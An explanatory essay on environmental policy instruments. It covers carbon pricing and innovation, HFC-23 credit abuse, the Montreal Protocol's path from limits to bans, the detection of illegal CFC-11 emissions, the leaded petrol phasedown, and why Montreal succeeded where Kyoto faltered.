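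Pollution pricing has a poorer record in developing countries. Stechemesser and colleagues found no large drop in electricity emissions there that coincided with a pricing policy, although pricing made up about 13% of the policies in that sector. OECD's *What works* (2025), which draws on the same study, attributes this partly to prices that were too low. State control of electricity markets may be another reason, because a power company that can't choose its fuel or set its own prices has little room to respond to a carbon tax.

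### Whether prices change what companies invent

Many of the cheapest emissions cuts need no new technology. In the first years of the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, power companies cut emissions mostly by running their gas-fired plants more and their coal-fired plants less. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) cites an estimate that such switching could provide at most a tenth of the cuts the EU needed by 2050. The rest depends on better technology, so it matters whether a carbon price also leads companies to invent it.

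*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2011) models how this could happen. The economy produces goods from a clean input and a dirty one, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. Each year scientists choose whether to improve clean machines or dirty ones, and they choose whichever pays more. Improving the more advanced technology tends to pay more because each improvement builds on a better machine and has more customers. Higher prices for the scarcer input encourage scientists to improve that input instead, but this effect is too weak if one input can easily replace the other. Fossil fuels start ahead, so scientists keep improving them and the gap widens. In the model, pollution then grows until the environment collapses.

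If scientists are equally likely to succeed with either technology, the model implies that, approximately:

profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research = (A₁ ÷ A₂)^((1 − α) × (ε − 1))

A₁ is the productivity of clean machines and A₂ that of dirty ones. The number α, between 0 and 1, reflects how important machines are in production. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If α is ⅓ and ε is 4, the exponent is 2. In that case, if clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones, clean research is only a quarter as profitable as dirty research.

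A subsidy that slightly more than quadruples the profit from clean research would persuade all the scientists to switch to it. If their work improves clean machines by 2% a year, those machines catch up with dirty ones after about 35 years. The government can end the subsidy soon after that, because clean research is then more profitable and scientists will stick with it. A tax on profits from dirty technology would work the same way.

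If the government starts ten years later, dirty machines will have improved by another 22%. The subsidy then has to multiply profits almost sixfold and last about 45 years instead of 35.

Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a carbon tax to reduce current emissions and a research subsidy to change future technology. A carbon tax alone could do both, but it would have to be so high that it reduced production more than necessary.

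A temporary policy is enough only if the clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes (here, ε of at least 1.5). If ε is between 1 and 1.5, dirty production keeps growing even after all the scientists have switched to clean technology, so the policy has to be permanent. If ε is below 1, the economy cannot grow without more of both inputs, and only an end to growth prevents disaster. Even with close substitutes, the environment must be able to absorb the pollution that continues during the changeover, so a subsidy that takes 35 years to work would not save a lake that dies in the tenth year.

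Car makers provide some of the best evidence that prices redirect research. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) examined car industry patents across 80 countries. A single oil price would be hard to learn from, because all car makers respond to the same world events. But they sell in different countries with different fuel taxes, so the researchers could calculate a separate fuel price for each firm (Hémous, 2024, *Green Innovation*, a lecture by one of the researchers). Firms that faced higher prices, including tax, patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less petrol and diesel engine technology. Firms also tended to keep working on the technologies they had worked on before, as the model predicts.

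Aghion and colleagues showed that prices influence research and that past research influences future research, which supports the model's mechanism. Their findings do not yet support its most hopeful conclusion, that an industry will stay clean after the government ends its support, because they did not observe such a case.

Permit markets have had a smaller effect on invention. The European market covers only plants above a certain size, so two similar companies can face different rules if one runs a large plant and the other runs several small ones. Calel and Dechezleprêtre used this difference to match 3,428 regulated firms with unregulated firms that had similar resources and patent histories, and compared what each group patented before and after 2005.

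Europe's carbon market increased low-carbon patents by 36.2% among the matched firms, equivalent to 9.1% across all of the roughly 5,500 regulated firms in the data. It did not reduce their research on other technologies. But these firms held only a small share of Europe's low-carbon patents, so the total rose by less than 1%. The market accounted for only about 2% of the surge in low-carbon patenting after 2005. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also found no clear effect on companies that had developed technology jointly with the regulated firms, though one might expect those companies to see new demand.

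These results cover the market's first five years, when permits cost about €10 on average and governments had probably issued too many. A higher price might have had a larger effect. Fuel taxes also reach many more companies than a permit market for large plants does, which may explain why researchers find that taxes have bigger effects on invention.

Researchers disagree about how much the American sulphur dioxide market encouraged invention. Schmalensee and Stavins believe that it gave firms much stronger reasons to innovate than traditional rules would have, but Calel and Dechezleprêtre cite research showing that patents for controlling sulphur dioxide fell steeply once trading began in 1995. Both can be true, because utilities found cheap ways to burn low-sulphur coal in boilers built for another kind, which lowered costs without producing many patents. Inventors also made scrubbers more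 efficient for a few years, but companies that could meet the cap by switching coal had little need for a breakthrough.

### Paying polluters to stop

A government can also put a price on pollution by paying firms to reduce it. Paying a factory $50 to cut one more tonne gives it the same incentive as taxing it $50 for emitting that tonne. But unlike a tax, a payment can make it profitable to create pollution in order to clean it up.

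The Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme, let companies in developing countries earn credits for cutting greenhouse gases and sell them to buyers in rich countries. Some of these companies made the refrigerant HCFC-22. Making it also produces HFC-23, an unwanted gas that traps 11,700 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Destroying a tonne of HFC-23 therefore earned up to 11,700 credits, and it was cheap to do.

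The German research group Oeko-Institut warned the UN about the likely result. It calculated that the credits would bring in about $4.50 for every kilogram of refrigerant, more than twice the production cost, so a factory could have profited from the credits even if it gave the refrigerant away.

The campaign group EIA (2010) reported that two plants produced less of the waste gas in periods when they couldn't claim credits, then more once they could. At several others, refrigerant production had been lower or more variable, then matched the maximum eligible for credits each year. According to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010), profits from the credits were up to five times those from selling the refrigerant. The refrigerant, HCFC-22, is itself a strong greenhouse gas and damages the ozone layer, and governments had already agreed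 to phase it out.

These groups were campaigning to change the rules, but the pattern at the plants is hard to explain otherwise. The UN scheme limited how much refrigerant production could earn credits, but Carbon Market Watch doubted that the limit worked, because production so often matched or exceeded it. The damage to the climate is less certain. Cautious rules elsewhere in the scheme left some real cuts without credits, which may have roughly offset the false cuts that earned them.

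A tax on HFC-23 would have given the factories the same reason to destroy the gas and no reason to make more. An order to destroy it would have done the same, at a small fraction of what the credits cost. Payments are safest when the government is paying for something useful in itself, such as research, and when a firm can't earn more by first making the problem worse.

### Prices that didn't last

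Australia introduced a carbon tax covering about 60% of its emissions in 2012 and repealed it in 2014. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found no reliable study of the tax's effect, and two years is very little time to detect one. Canada's government stopped charging consumers for carbon in April 2025 but kept a separate price for large industrial emitters.

In the United States, opposition prevented a national carbon market. The 1990 law that created the sulphur dioxide market passed the Senate by 89 votes to 11, with support from 87% of Republicans. In 2009 a bill to create a similar market for carbon dioxide passed the House of Representatives by only 219 to 212, with support from 4% of Republicans, and the Senate abandoned its version a year later. Opponents called the policy "cap-and-tax". Schmalensee and Stavins find this ironic, since Republican administrations had developed and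 championed such markets.

Repeal especially weakens the argument that a temporary price can change technology for good. In the example above, the subsidy had to last 35 years. If a new government cancels it after two years, dirty research is still far more profitable and the scientists go back to it. Companies that expect a repeal may never switch, because a new technology can take longer to pay for itself than a government stays in office.

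Pollution taxes and permit markets have been most dependable for cutting pollution cheaply across many polluters, as long as the pollution can be measured and the penalty for cheating is high enough. Carbon dioxide emissions have typically fallen by 5% to 15% after a carbon price took effect. This is a real gain, but it doesn't guarantee that emissions will stay below a catastrophic threshold.

No carbon price in these studies has come close to ending emissions, and few governments have set one high enough to test whether it could. Stechemesser and colleagues calculated that if all 41 countries repeated an average success once in every sector before 2030, they would close only 26% of the gap between their projected emissions and those consistent with their climate goals. Prices have helped eliminate a pollutant where the law also set an end date or a shrinking limit, as when American refiners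 traded credits while the government phased out leaded petrol.

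## How did the Montreal Protocol phase out ozone-depleting chemicals?

The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the Montreal Protocol, reported in November 2026 that governments had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting chemicals. The treaty first required a modest cut and eventually imposed a prohibition. Governments used taxes, permits and payments to move from the cut to the prohibition.

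### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Chemists looking for a safer refrigerant developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. CFCs don't burn or poison people. By the middle of the century, manufacturers were using them in air conditioners, plastics and hairspray, as the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) recounts.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs were dangerous because they were so stable. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen, then releases the atom it took and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. A thinner ozone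 layer lets through more of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

Nobody had yet observed any such loss, so governments and companies began with the cheapest steps. Some firms took CFCs out of their spray cans, where other propellants worked as well. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. The European Community settled for a 30% cut in aerosol use and a ceiling on production capacity. World production fell for several years, then rose again as demand grew for CFCs in refrigeration, foam and solvents, uses that these measures had barely restricted.

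In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but not to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this ozone hole. Scientists were still arguing about its cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

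The 1987 treaty limited ozone-depleting chemicals rather than banning them. Richer countries agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% starting in 1993 and by 50% starting in 1998. They also agreed to freeze their use of halons, a group of even more destructive chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

A 50% cut could not have solved the problem, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for so long. In the mid-1980s, the atmosphere held roughly 8 million tonnes of CFC-12, a common refrigerant, and lost about 1% of it a year, while the world released about 400,000 tonnes a year. Only about 80,000 tonnes disappeared each year, so the total grew by about 320,000 tonnes. If emissions had halved, it would still have grown by about 120,000 tonnes a year. Emissions had to fall by about 80% just to stop the total rising, and by more to bring it down.

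### How the cuts became bans

Under the Montreal Protocol, members review the treaty's limits at least every four years and can tighten them. Before each review, panels of experts report on the science, the environmental effects, the available technology and the costs. The experts set out options and leave the decisions to governments. According to the Stimson Center, the technology panel recruited people from industry because the newest methods had not yet appeared in scientific journals. Engineers who were replacing CFCs could therefore tell governments which uses already had a good substitute.

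Members can vote to speed up the schedule for a chemical that the treaty already covers, and the new schedule binds all of them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members have passed five amendments. In London in 1990, they replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

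The table shows the main deadlines after all these changes.

| Chemical | Main uses | Richer countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halons | Fire extinguishers | 1994 | 2010 |
| CFCs | Cooling, foam, aerosols, solvents | 1996 | 2010 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Solvent, ingredient for CFCs | 1996 | 2010 |
| Methyl chloroform | Solvent | 1996 | 2015 |
| Methyl bromide | Killing pests in soil and cargo | 2005 | 2015 |
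| HCFCs | Temporary replacement for CFCs | 2020 | 2030 |
| HFCs | Later replacement for CFCs and HCFCs | 85% cut by 2036 | 80% to 85% cut by 2045 or 2047 |

Each limit covers a group of chemicals, weighted by how much ozone they destroy. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as one tonne, but a tonne of CFC-113, a solvent, counts as 0.8. While the limits were still above zero, a country could meet them by cutting whichever CFC was easiest to replace. For example, electronics firms found other ways to clean circuit boards, which left more of the allowance for refrigeration.

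The deadlines apply to new production and trade, not to every use. Owners of old fridges and car air conditioners could keep running them and refill them with recycled gas. This made the ban much cheaper because nobody had to scrap working equipment, but it also meant emissions would continue for decades after production stopped.

### How every country came to join

Countries outside the treaty could have taken over the business that members were giving up. This is called leakage, when a restricted activity moves to a place without the restriction. To prevent it, the treaty banned members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members. Members also stopped importing from them some products that contained the chemicals, such as fridges. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to buy CFCs or sell goods made with them. The rule was fairly easy to enforce because only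 about 15 manufacturers made the chemicals when the ozone hole became a public concern.

Trade restrictions alone would have been harsh on countries that had done little to cause the problem. The protocol gave developing countries with low CFC use ten extra years to meet the first limits, but China and India still did not join. India worried that it would depend on richer countries for the replacement technology. At the London meeting in 1990, richer countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which helped persuade China and India to join.

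The Fund pays the extra cost of complying. If a fridge factory has to spend $1 million on new equipment that will also save it $200,000 in materials, the Fund covers $800,000. Seven developing and seven richer countries sit on its executive committee, and any decision needs a majority of each group. The Fund had received $5 billion by November 2023. Since it pays mostly for conversions and closures, factories have less reason to increase their pollution to earn more, as some did under the carbon credit scheme for HFC-23.

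Countries that fall behind go before a ten-member committee, which tries to help them before anyone considers punishment. Many report their own failures because this can bring them more time or assistance. In 1995 Russia announced that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. Other countries in the treaty restricted its exports of the chemicals, and donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000.

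Every country has ratified the treaty. It's hard to tell how much of this is due to the trade restrictions and how much to the Fund, because both applied to most developing countries at once. Neither would have worked as well alone. Without the Fund, large countries such as China and India might have relied on their own markets and stayed out, and without the restrictions, a country could have refused to join and sold CFCs to whoever still wanted them.

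Funding is now a source of tension. During negotiations in Kigali, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that a panel of experts estimated the Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. Governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million unspent from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat considers this adequate, although it is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate.

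### Exemptions

A complete ban can do harm if a few uses have no substitute, as with the CFC inhalers that people with asthma relied on. Members therefore allowed production to continue for essential uses, meaning those that were necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and had no workable alternative. Governments had to apply for a set quantity for a limited time. Manufacturers eventually developed inhalers without CFCs.

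Farmers got a similar exemption for critical uses of methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in the soil. China was due to end these uses by 2015 but obtained exemptions for growing ginger until 2018. A separate exemption, with no end date, covers fumigation to stop pests from spreading through trade. *Exceptional use* (Ornelas Van Horne and Johnston, 2026) found that people were still applying methyl bromide in 36 of California's 58 counties between 2016 and 2022, although the phase-out date was 2005.

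The exemption for feedstocks has probably done the most damage. Factories may still make ozone-depleting chemicals if they use them up as ingredients for something else. Governments allowed this because they thought only 0.5% of the chemicals would escape and that production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research that found both assumptions wrong. Feedstock use rose 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes. At current rates, this could delay the recovery of the ozone layer outside the polar regions by around seven years.

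### Taxes and permits inside the ban

The treaty set limits for countries but left each government to decide how to meet them. The United States used both tradable permits and a tax.

From 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency gave producers and importers tradable allowances based on how much they had produced or imported in 1986. The agency issued fewer allowances as the treaty's limits fell. When Congress wrote the system into law in 1990, it required each trade to reduce total production slightly, so the agency cancelled a small share of the allowances in each trade.

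The problem with giving away the allowances was that companies could profit from the scarcity the law created. If a pound of CFC costs $1 to make but sells for $3 once it becomes scarce, a company with free allowances makes an extra $2 a pound. Congress wanted some of this money, partly to reduce the budget deficit. In January 1990 it introduced a tax of $1.37 per pound of CFC-11, with different rates for other chemicals depending on how much ozone they destroyed. By 1995 the rate for CFC-11 was $5.35.

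In this example, a $1.37 tax would take part of the companies' windfall, but buyers would still pay $3 and production would stay at the limit. A $4 tax would raise the price to at least $5, and buyers would want less than the limit allowed. The tax, rather than the limit, would then hold production down, and the allowances would be worth almost nothing. American production did run below the limit in the early 1990s, which suggests that the tax helped. But customers also knew that a ban was coming and would have started to switch anyway.

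The combination of a tax and a limit was stricter than the hybrid that Roberts and Spence proposed, in which firms can exceed a limit if they pay enough. American companies had to pay the tax and still couldn't exceed the limit. The tax encouraged companies to make cuts early, before the deadline ended production.

High prices also encouraged smuggling. Millions of American cars still needed CFC-12 for their air conditioning, and the gas was much cheaper in countries that could legally make it until 2010. In the mid-1990s customs officers in Miami reportedly ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among smuggled goods by value. A ban without a tax would have encouraged smuggling in a similar way, because scarcity raises prices too. Smuggling was probably unavoidable as long as some countries had a later deadline.

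### DuPont and the substitutes

DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if credible evidence showed they threatened health. It began looking for substitutes but largely gave up around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it endorsed international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them.

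On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), explain DuPont's support for regulation mainly by its commercial interests. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and many other firms could make them. The substitutes were harder to make, and DuPont was well placed to sell them. But they cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, recalled that some European producers suspected at the time that American companies already had substitutes and were using the ozone scare to win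 their customers.

The timing doesn't fit well with the suspicion that DuPont had a secret substitute. A company that had one would be unlikely to tell senators in March 1988 that large cuts were unnecessary, then reverse itself within three weeks. The panel's report seems to have changed DuPont's position on a complete phase-out. Profit better explains its earlier support for limits. American environmental groups were suing to force their government to act, and DuPont would have been worse off under American law alone than under a treaty that also bound its foreign competitors.

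Science and profit both mattered, and they reinforced each other. Better evidence made regulation more likely, which made research into substitutes worth paying for. Better substitutes made governments willing to regulate more strictly. It is doubtful that the substitutes would have arrived without the treaty, since DuPont had stopped looking for them when the threat of regulation went away.

Industry didn't always favour the best substitutes. HCFCs still destroy some ozone, so governments had to phase them out as well. HFCs don't destroy ozone, but many warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, members agreed to reduce them. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). A company that has invested in a replacement wants to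 sell it for as long as possible, so a phase-out can create an industry that resists later phase-outs.

### What the treaty achieved

The world used more than a million tonnes of CFCs in 1986, weighted by the harm they do to ozone, and the legal limit for most uses is now zero. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because much of the CFC gas already released is still in the air.

Paul Newman and colleagues, in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), simulated a world in which production of these chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The real ozone layer outside the polar regions was about 2% thinner in 2017–2020 than its 1964–1980 average, according to *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*.

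The simulated damage also had a catastrophic threshold. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed fairly steady until about 2053, so a regulator who watched only tropical ozone would have seen little wrong for decades. That ozone then almost disappeared within five years. As the air there cooled, the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole began near the equator.

Newman's simulation probably overstates what the treaty itself prevented, because it assumes that governments would have done nothing for 80 years, even as sunburn became much more common. It would be fairer to compare the treaty with the weaker policies they might have adopted instead, such as the aerosol bans or a 50% cut. But CFCs last so long that a late response would have left the ozone layer damaged for most of a century.

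The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

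A single year is poor evidence of a trend because weather also affects the size of the ozone hole. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, because unusual winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. Even so, Newman, quoted by the US atmospheric agency NOAA (2026), estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

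### The factories that broke the ban

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mostly in insulating foam. Every country had agreed to stop making it by 2010. Governments reported that production had been close to zero since 2006, so anyone who relied on their reports would have thought the problem was over.

Scientists at NOAA and elsewhere were also measuring CFC-11 in air samples from remote sites around the world. If nobody releases any, the amount in the atmosphere falls by roughly 2% a year. Leaks from old fridges and foam slow the fall, but those leaks should decline too. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the amount fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012 and then only about half as fast.

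The decline in CFC-11 could have slowed without anyone cheating. Winds could have changed how quickly the gas reached the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it, or people could have been demolishing more old buildings with CFC-11 in their insulation. Montzka and colleagues concluded that changing winds could explain only part of the slowdown. The difference in CFC-11 concentrations between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a new source in the north. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and thought new production was the most likely cause. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* later confirmed that leaks from old equipment and foam could not account for the rise.

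Air samples from Hawaii suggested that the CFC-11 was coming from eastern Asia, but they weren't enough to identify the country. Within weeks of the paper's publication, the *New York Times* and the campaign group EIA reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using the gas. Eighteen companies in ten provinces confirmed this to EIA, and some explained that it was cheaper than the legal alternative.

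Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan provided independent evidence. Both are close enough to China to record a spike in CFC-11 when polluted air blows over, and the spikes had grown since 2012. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used weather data to work out where the air had come from. Emissions from eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces, were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. This increase accounted for 40% to 60% of the global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

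The region was also emitting more CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride than expected. Both can escape when factories make CFC-11, so *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* treats them as a sign that CFC-11 was being made there as well as used. China had earlier agreed to close its CFC plants in return for $150 million from the Multilateral Fund. The plants covered by that deal closed, but the deal couldn't prevent new ones from opening.

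The Chinese authorities found and shut several illegal plants. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) put the region's emissions at about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, no higher than before the violation began. Global emissions also fell that year to roughly their earlier level. But some of the illegal gas is still inside foam and will leak out over the coming decades.

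Enforcement worked here because scientists could measure the banned gas itself and compare the results with decades of earlier measurements, without relying on anyone's paperwork. Investigators could then look for the factories responsible, and the Chinese government, which had the power to close them, chose to do so. If it had refused, other countries could have threatened to restrict its trade or withhold its money from the Fund, but these threats weren't needed, so we don't know whether they would have worked.

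The response was also slow. The first paper on the rise in emissions appeared about five years after the rise began, and scientists published its source a year later. This delay was tolerable because a few years of extra emissions slow the ozone layer's recovery but don't cause sudden damage. It would matter far more if one violation could cause a disaster.

Scientists were also lucky that the factories were near the stations at Gosan and Hateruma. Otherwise, they would have known that someone was cheating but not where. Nobody has fully explained the rest of the global rise, and large parts of the world still have no nearby station. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* found that the region still released about 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year, more than a decade after the phase-out of most uses. Countries also report far less HFC-23 than scientists observe in the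 atmosphere. Governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 discussed new monitoring stations and stronger measures against illegal trade, but could not agree on either.

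## What decided whether incentives were enough or a prohibition was needed?

Governments phased out leaded petrol in much the same way as CFCs. They tightened the limits for years, with some letting firms trade under those limits, and then banned what was left. Other prohibitions have been much less successful.

### How a market helped to end leaded petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. Lead also harms children's brains and raises adults' blood pressure. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) explains that the first American restrictions were meant to protect catalytic converters rather than health. New cars from the 1975 model year had converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins a converter. In 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency therefore required larger petrol stations to sell unleaded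 fuel, and car makers to fit these cars with a filler that only an unleaded nozzle could enter.

Older cars still ran on leaded petrol, so from 1979 the agency also limited how much lead refineries could use. Small refineries struggled because they lacked the equipment to make good fuel without lead, and in the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the rules. Then new evidence of the health risks came out, and several large refiners that had already paid for the equipment realised strict limits would give them an advantage over competitors that hadn't. Trading let the administration keep the limits and still give small refineries some relief.

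From late 1982 each refinery had to keep the average amount of lead in a gallon of its leaded petrol within a limit, or buy credits from a refinery that had used less than its limit allowed. If the limit was 0.5 grams and a refinery made a million gallons with 0.3 grams in each, it could sell credits for the 200,000 grams it hadn't used. During 1985 refineries could also save credits to use by the end of 1987, and they saved 10.6 billion grams' worth. The limit fell from 1.1 grams to 0.5 in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986.

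Newell and Rogers estimate that trading and saving credits cut the cost by hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, Kerr and Newell found that trading widened the gap in who bought equipment to replace lead, between refineries that could do so cheaply and those that couldn't, which tended to buy credits instead. *Leading the Charge*, a history of the programme, argues that the savings mattered most because they helped create agreement on tighter limits.

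Refinery rules, including trading, accounted for only about 36% of the fall in lead between 1979 and 1988. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with ones designed for unleaded fuel, so an equipment rule from 1974 reduced lead more than the later limits did.

Trading also made cheating easier. Because the limit was an average, anyone who diluted leaded petrol with alcohol lowered the average and earned credits. The agency had expected reports from about 250 refineries, but by early 1986 some 600 alcohol blenders, mainly large service stations, were reporting trades too, and their paperwork was full of errors. Some traders claimed credits for petrol that nobody had made, and false credits could be traded several times before the agency noticed. A ban is easier to check, because an inspector who finds lead in a tank doesn't have to work out whether someone else's cleaner petrol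 made up for it.

In 1985 the agency estimated that cutting lead from 0.1 grams to zero would cost refiners $149 million and bring benefits of $193 million to $635 million. But it waited because it believed some older engines needed a little lead. The ban took effect in 1996, when hardly any leaded petrol remained.

Other countries followed without a treaty requiring it. A treaty was less necessary than for CFCs because lead from exhausts mostly harms people nearby, so a country that bans leaded petrol gets most of the benefit. China and India had already stopped using it in cars when the UN Environment Programme began a campaign against it in 2002. But Algeria, the last country to sell it, did not stop until July 2021, 25 years after the American ban.

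### DDT, alcohol and petrol cars

Farmers used the insecticide DDT widely after the Second World War. It lasts for years, builds up in animals' fat and thins the eggshells of birds of prey. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals, ended the use of DDT in farming but let countries spray it against the insects that spread malaria and other diseases, only where they have no safe, effective and affordable alternative. These countries must report what they use, and the treaty's members regularly review whether anyone still needs it.

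South Africa's experience had already shown how dangerous a complete ban on DDT could be. In 1996 the country stopped spraying DDT inside houses and switched to another type of insecticide. Mosquitoes resistant to the new insecticide spread, and by 2000 the country had more than 60,000 malaria cases a year, several times as many as before the switch. The government brought DDT back that year and introduced better drugs soon afterwards, and cases fell steeply. The drugs explain some of the fall, but a treaty that took DDT away would have been hard to defend. Exempting malaria control from a ban also has a drawback, because someone has to keep making DDT and some of it can end up back on farms.

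When the United States banned alcohol in 1920, drinkers had no substitute they wanted, and anyone with sugar and yeast could make more. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60% or 70%. Prohibition therefore reduced drinking more than its reputation suggests. But it also gave criminals a large business, and the country repealed it in 1933.

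The European Union is now weakening a ban that hasn't taken effect. A 2023 law requires new cars to emit no carbon dioxide from 2035, which would end sales of new petrol and diesel cars. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a 90% cut instead, after months of industry pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Europe Eases Combustion Engine Ban to Help Ailing Industry* (2025). On 4 November 2026 the European Parliament's environment committee voted by 48 to 30 to lower the cut further, to 87.5%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). The committee would also let car makers cover another 7.5 percentage points with credits for low-carbon European steel. Parliament planned a further vote for December, according to *Antes de llegar a 2035, el coche de combustión tiene otra cita* (Durán, 2026). It must then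 agree on a text with national governments, so the 100% target is still the law for now.

Under the 87.5% target, one in eight new cars could still emit as much as the average new car did in 2021, if all the others were electric. That gives car makers a reason to keep their engine factories open and to lobby for the next concession, whereas under a complete ban they would know that those factories had no future in Europe.

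A substitute has to be viable for producers as well as consumers, which helps explain this retreat even though electric cars are a good substitute for most drivers. DuPont expected to make money from replacing CFCs, whereas car makers around the world are struggling to make electric cars profitable. The day before the Commission's proposal, Ford announced $19.5 billion in charges from overhauling its electric car business. European companies also face strong Chinese competitors. And a deadline 12 years away gives an industry time to get the deadline changed as well as to prepare for it.

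### Why Montreal did better than Kyoto

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, richer countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008 to 2012. The treaty set no limits for developing countries. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and world emissions kept rising. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the Montreal and Kyoto protocols fared so differently mainly because of what American leaders thought their own country would gain and lose from each.

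The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it almost $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country joined, the benefits would be almost $1.4 trillion. For the Kyoto Protocol, Sunstein cites William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer's estimate that the likely American cost was $325 billion. Prominent studies suggested that the benefits to the country would be far smaller. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan for strong action on ozone. Ten years later it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy.

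Britain resisted limits on CFCs, which one of its largest companies exported, but later pushed for limits on greenhouse gases. Russia accepted a Kyoto target equal to its 1990 emissions when it was already 30% below that level, which left it with valuable permits to sell. Differences in how much governments care about the environment don't easily explain these positions.

The United States had good reason to cut CFCs on its own, but doing so would not have saved the ozone layer. Forecasters at the time expected the world to lose half of its ozone by 2100 if nobody acted, 49% if only the United States did, and 1.2% under the treaty. Other countries' growing use of CFCs would have cancelled out almost all the benefit of the American cuts.

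These estimates are shaky. The skin cancer figures run to the year 2165, so they depend heavily on how much weight the analyst gives to people who aren't born yet. Sunstein answers that he is explaining what governments did, so what matters is what they believed. Magraw (2008) replied that cost-benefit analysis can't meaningfully be applied to climate change at all, and that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. The second point helps explain Sunstein's result. A few companies made CFCs, and the largest could easily do without them. Almost every business burns fossil fuels or buys something from a business that does, which is a large part of why cutting emissions looked so expensive.

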